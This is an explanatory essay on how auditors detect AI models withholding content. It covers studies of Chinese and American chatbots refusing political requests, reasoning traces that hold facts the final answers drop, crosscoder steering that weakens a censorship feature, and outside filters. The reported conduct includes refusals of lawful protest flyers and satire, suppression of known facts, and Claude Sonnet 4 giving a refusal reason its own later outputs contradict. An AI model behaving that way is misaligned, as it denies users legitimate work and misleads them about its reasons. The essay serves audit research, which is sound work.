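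Combinations of groups quickly become too rare to measure. If 1.7% of Americans are non-binary and 0.4% are Pacific Islanders, and the two are independent, about one American in 14,700 is both. An auditor would need about 44,000 stories without such a character to rule out proportional representation, and about 440,000 to show that the ratio is below 0.1. With fewer stories, the auditor should report the upper bound instead of a ratio of zero. Naming the combination in the prompt would produce enough stories to study how the model portrays these people, but the auditor couldn't use those stories to measure how often it leaves them out.

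## Detecting suppressed topics and omitted facts

A model can also omit something the user asks for by name. If it fails to describe the 1989 crackdown on protesters in Tiananmen Square, it may never have learned about the event, or it may be withholding what it learned. To prove suppression, an auditor needs evidence that the model has the missing information.

### Asking different models the same questions

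Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times.

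BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The two groups differed less clearly in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which was within the GPT models' range of 6 to 10%.

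Inaccurate answers are weak evidence of suppression. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This could be a deliberate evasion, or the model may have made it up because it had learned little about him. The refusal count is similarly ambiguous because Pan and Xu's search phrases included "I do not know", which may have been true.

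The study's main control was a set of 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so general weakness or caution doesn't fully explain the Chinese models' refusals. But this control doesn't separate suppression from ignorance, because Chinese censors have spent decades removing text about protests, and a model trained on Chinese text is least likely to have learned about the sensitive subjects.

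Pan and Xu therefore also compared languages, because if gaps in Chinese text were the whole explanation, the models should do much better in English. The models refused less in English, but language made much less difference than where the model came from. Pan and Xu conclude that government regulation may be an important factor, but caution that their comparison can't establish this.

### Changing only the country

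It is hard to say why one model refuses more than another, because models differ in so many ways. A cleaner test is to change one detail of a request to the same model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version set in China. Ignorance is a poor explanation for this, because a model can't know more about a fictional place than about China.

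The Chinese models' refusals also depended more on whether a request could help people organize than on whether it opposed the government. They more often refused requests to mobilize people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles Chinese social media censorship, which often tolerates criticism but removes posts that could lead to collective action. The models' refusals were broader, however, and included some criticism with little potential to organize anyone, even though the models could tell criticism from organizing when tested.

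Findings differ on whether the country matters. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) concluded that it had no effect on refusals, so the effect may depend on the models and prompts.

American models can show the same kind of difference. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek by asking for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. (The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.) Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second. Without the DeepSeek models, the averages are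 about 34% and 16%.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the eight models for which the report states both rates.

| Model | Refused, places that enforce such laws | Refused, other places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
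| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Local law can't fully explain the refusals, because Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four places with permissive laws.

In at least one case, a model refused requests even though it clearly had relevant material. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping, but when the Oversight Board asked it whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, it mentioned the suppression of dissent and human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet in its reasoning.

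The Board could not determine why the models refused. They might have learned a bias from their training data, or their developers might have restricted them on purpose. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a separate study in which scholars at American universities found that US-built models are vulnerable to foreign controls when trained on non-English text that governments have influenced. A model trained only on a government's version of events may repeat that version without suppressing anything it learned.

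### Facts that most other models mention

A model can also leave out an important fact without visibly refusing to answer. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for such omissions in 14 models' descriptions of 2,371 political figures. Another language model checked each description against lists of international crimes, human rights and development goals, and recorded whether the description said that the person had helped or harmed each one. If at least 80% of the models mentioned that a leader had committed war crimes, for example, the researchers counted an omission for any model that didn't.

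This rule needs no reference text, but it can't detect an omission that several models share. At least 12 of the 14 models must mention a fact to meet the 80% threshold, so the rule can detect an omission by at most two models on any one fact. The study included three Chinese models: DeepSeek, Qwen and Wenxiaoyan. If all three left out a fact that the other 11 mentioned, only 79% of the models would have mentioned it, and the rule would record no omission. This may be one reason the models agreed on an accusation or credit related to a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China (16%), compared with 25% of those born elsewhere in Asia. With only nine figures, a single omission changes a model's rate for China by 11 percentage points.

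The majority can also be wrong. The 14 models included two versions of Gemini and two of Llama, and versions of the same model probably share some errors but count as separate votes. If 12 models repeated a false accusation from a widely copied web page, the rule would penalize the two that left it out. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly Western selection of models might exaggerate omissions by non-Western models.

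Answer length can also affect omission rates. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had high omission rates, but they also wrote the shortest descriptions, averaging 1,011 to 1,155 tokens, compared with 1,687 to 2,884 for the other models. The study counted whether a description left out at least one agreed fact, which magnifies small differences. Suppose a person has five such facts. A model that mentions each one 95% of the time will omit at least one in 23% of its descriptions, while a model that mentions each one 80% of the time, perhaps only because it writes less, will do so in 67%.

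An auditor could ask every model for a biography of the same length and then ask directly about each missing fact. A correct answer would show that the model could have included the fact, but it wouldn't prove suppression, because any short biography leaves out most of what its author could include. It would be stronger evidence if a model omitted accusations against leaders of the country where it was developed more often than similar accusations against other leaders.

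### When the reasoning contains more than the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show what information they had available for that answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used this reasoning to audit DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China, and compared its reasoning with its final answer on each topic. They did the same for 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

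Of the 646 sensitive prompts, 12 (1.9%) produced an error or an empty response. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the answer contained none. A count of refusals would have missed these 72, most of which involved criticism of the Chinese government or calls for collective action.

None of the 20 unrelated topics had this problem, but that is a small control group. If the true rate for such topics were also 11%, there would be a 10% chance of finding no cases among 20. A finer measure, the share of keywords from the reasoning that the answer repeated, gives better support. This share was significantly smaller for sensitive topics than for unrelated ones. Matching keywords is still crude, since an answer can discuss a subject in different words.

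Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, and treated its output as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "government" often appeared in V3's output but not in R1's actual answer. But so did "comment", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which a model might use to review a draft. V3 may sometimes have been evaluating the reasoning instead of answering the original question, so the word lists are much weaker evidence than the 72 irrelevant answers.

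Comparing a model's reasoning with its answers works only if the model produces reasoning. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 skipped its reasoning in 96% of its refusals. The model also skipped reasoning in many ordinary short answers, so missing reasoning doesn't prove suppression.

### Comparing the internal features of two models

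An auditor with access to two models' weights can compare their internal activity directly. A *crosscoder* extends the sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of features from a single model, to two models at once. It works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, and the auditor records the internal activity of each.
2. The crosscoder learns one list of features. Each feature has a direction in the first model's activity and a corresponding direction in the second's.
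3. It uses the same few active features to rebuild the activity of both models.
4. The auditor looks for features that help to rebuild only one of them.

For each feature, the auditor can calculate

share belonging to model A = length of its direction in A / (length in A + length in B)

A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means that only model A does. Training favors shared features because they help rebuild both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves some features for each model and prevents them from contributing to the other.

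One study compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model. Qwen and DeepSeek each had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing requests on copyright grounds.

The features' effects were tested by *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model is writing. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the Communist Party feature was strengthened, and a more truthful answer when that feature was weakened. This is strong evidence of suppression, because weakening the feature gave the model no new information about the event.

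With the copyright feature, by contrast, the model usually couldn't accurately reproduce the text it had refused to provide. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work.

Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't specify in advance which differences the crosscoder should find, but they chose which results to investigate by screening the features for potentially concerning ones. Earlier research had also led them to expect political differences. Of the three main findings, only the copyright feature was a surprise. Most features that seemed exclusive to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five versions of the Llama and Qwen comparison, and the American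 exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three.

A feature found only in Qwen doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept, because Llama may represent it in another way. Auditors still need to test what each model can generate about the concept.

### Finding refused topics that nobody has listed

Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall of China, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. An auditor would be unlikely to include this topic in a list of sensitive subjects.

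Rager and colleagues developed an automated search for refused topics. It begins with a single generic term and repeats three steps:

1. *Generate.* The auditor uses a prompting technique that makes the model list sensitive subjects related to a term.
2. *Remove duplicates.* Software compares the embeddings of the new terms with those it has already collected and discards close matches.
3. *Verify.* The model writes six requests about each new term, and the auditor submits them to it. If the model fails to write or answer at least half of them, the term counts as refused and becomes a starting point for another round.

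The third step matters because a model could name a subject as forbidden and then discuss it freely. But this step can miss topics that the model refuses only sometimes. If a model refuses 30% of requests about a topic, there is about a 26% chance that it will refuse at least three of the six requests.

Rager and colleagues tested the search on Tulu 3 8B, which learned to refuse 36 topics, according to its public training data. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the search found 83% of them. The paper's abstract gives this as 31 topics, but its detailed table adds up to 30, which matches the 83%. Simply asking the model what it refuses found 28 topics (77%) and needed fewer prompts. Neither method found six of the topics, most of which looked harmless, such as requests to share a dream or express curiosity.

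These results also show how capture-recapture can fail. The search found 30 topics, including all 28 found by simply asking. The dual-system formula therefore estimates a total of 30 × 28 / 28 = 30 topics, which suggests that none are left to find, but both lists missed six topics.

The search was more useful on the DeepSeek model, where it found refusals on many subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Asking the model directly revealed none of them. Nobody outside the company has a complete list of the topics the model refuses, so the share the search found is unknown. Tulu's 83% may be a poor estimate of that share because Tulu, unlike the DeepSeek model, listed most of its refused topics when asked.

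The search also found refusals in a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the AI company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. At full precision, the retrained model discussed the sensitive subjects, but a compressed version refused ten groups of topics that the full version answered. Compression only rounds the model's numbers, so it can't have taught the model which subjects to refuse. The retraining had apparently left some of the old behavior in place. Perplexity's public service was using the compressed version until the company fixed the problem in April 2025, so auditors need to test the version that people use.

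### Filters outside the model

A chatbot may refuse because of its weights or because separate software blocks the question or answer. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined these outside filters in five Chinese chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They submitted 80 questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each, and compared the data each service sent to the browser with what appeared on the screen.

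Sometimes the answer sent to the browser differed from what appeared on the screen. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, then replaced it on the screen with a content warning. This is the most direct evidence of withholding in any of these studies, because the model had already written the answer.

Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 question versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Filters that examined the question were very consistent. In every service except Baidu's, a question that triggered one did so in all five runs. Filters that examined the answer were much less predictable, because the model's wording changed from run to run. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but in only 29 of these did it block the answer in all five runs. A single test would therefore miss many of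 the questions that a service sometimes blocks.

Users often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter outside it. DeepSeek's website gave no special warning when its filter blocked a question, and Doubao's filter message looked like an ordinary answer. Noels and colleagues treat identical replies to different questions as a sign of a prewritten message from outside the model. This clue is useful but not conclusive, because the compressed Perplexity model also gave a stock apology, and its refusals came from its weights.

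If a model's weights are public, the most reliable way to test whether the service around it causes a refusal is to run the model without that service. Any remaining refusal must come from the weights or from instructions the auditor has supplied. For closed models, an auditor can use whatever settings the provider offers. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so those filters didn't cause the refusals it measured. However, the Board could not examine how the companies had trained the models.

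*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out that a filter in a company's service affects only people who use that service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model. The researchers found the stronger refusals about China even among models with public weights. The form of a restriction can also vary with language. In Chinese, the models changed the subject more often than they refused openly.

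### When withholding is legitimate

Some withholding is widely accepted. All the main models that Rager and colleagues examined refused requests about weapons, fraud, self-harm and sexual content involving children, but they differed greatly on politics. The Oversight Board thinks companies should remove content that incites violence. It objects when models refuse requests for political criticism, which international human rights law protects.

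The harder cases are requests that are lawful in one place and dangerous in another. A protest flyer criticizing the Thai king could put someone in prison, and several models cited such risks when refusing. But the Board made its requests from Australia, where a refusal may prevent lawful criticism without protecting anyone. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 refused political requests that showed negligible malicious intent, which makes safety a less convincing explanation for the refusals.

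A refusal can be legally required and still be political censorship. Chinese regulations, for example, require companies to keep models from producing content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a proposed US Federal Trade Commission policy against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert considers that concern speculative but the Board's findings a real problem.

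An auditor can report what a model withholds without resolving these disputes. The auditor can state which requests the model refused, which closely matched requests it answered, the evidence that it had the content, and whether the restriction was in the weights or the service. "Withheld" is a better word for this than "censored" because researchers define censorship in different ways. Pan and Xu use the term for restrictions that a government requires, while Noels and colleagues include omissions that nobody intended.

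The audit should also record the reason the model gave for refusing and check whether its other responses are consistent with that reason. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and at one point wrote that it could not make one about any "specific political leader". It then made all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. Those flyers contradict the reason it gave, though there may still have been a good reason to refuse the Saudi flyer.
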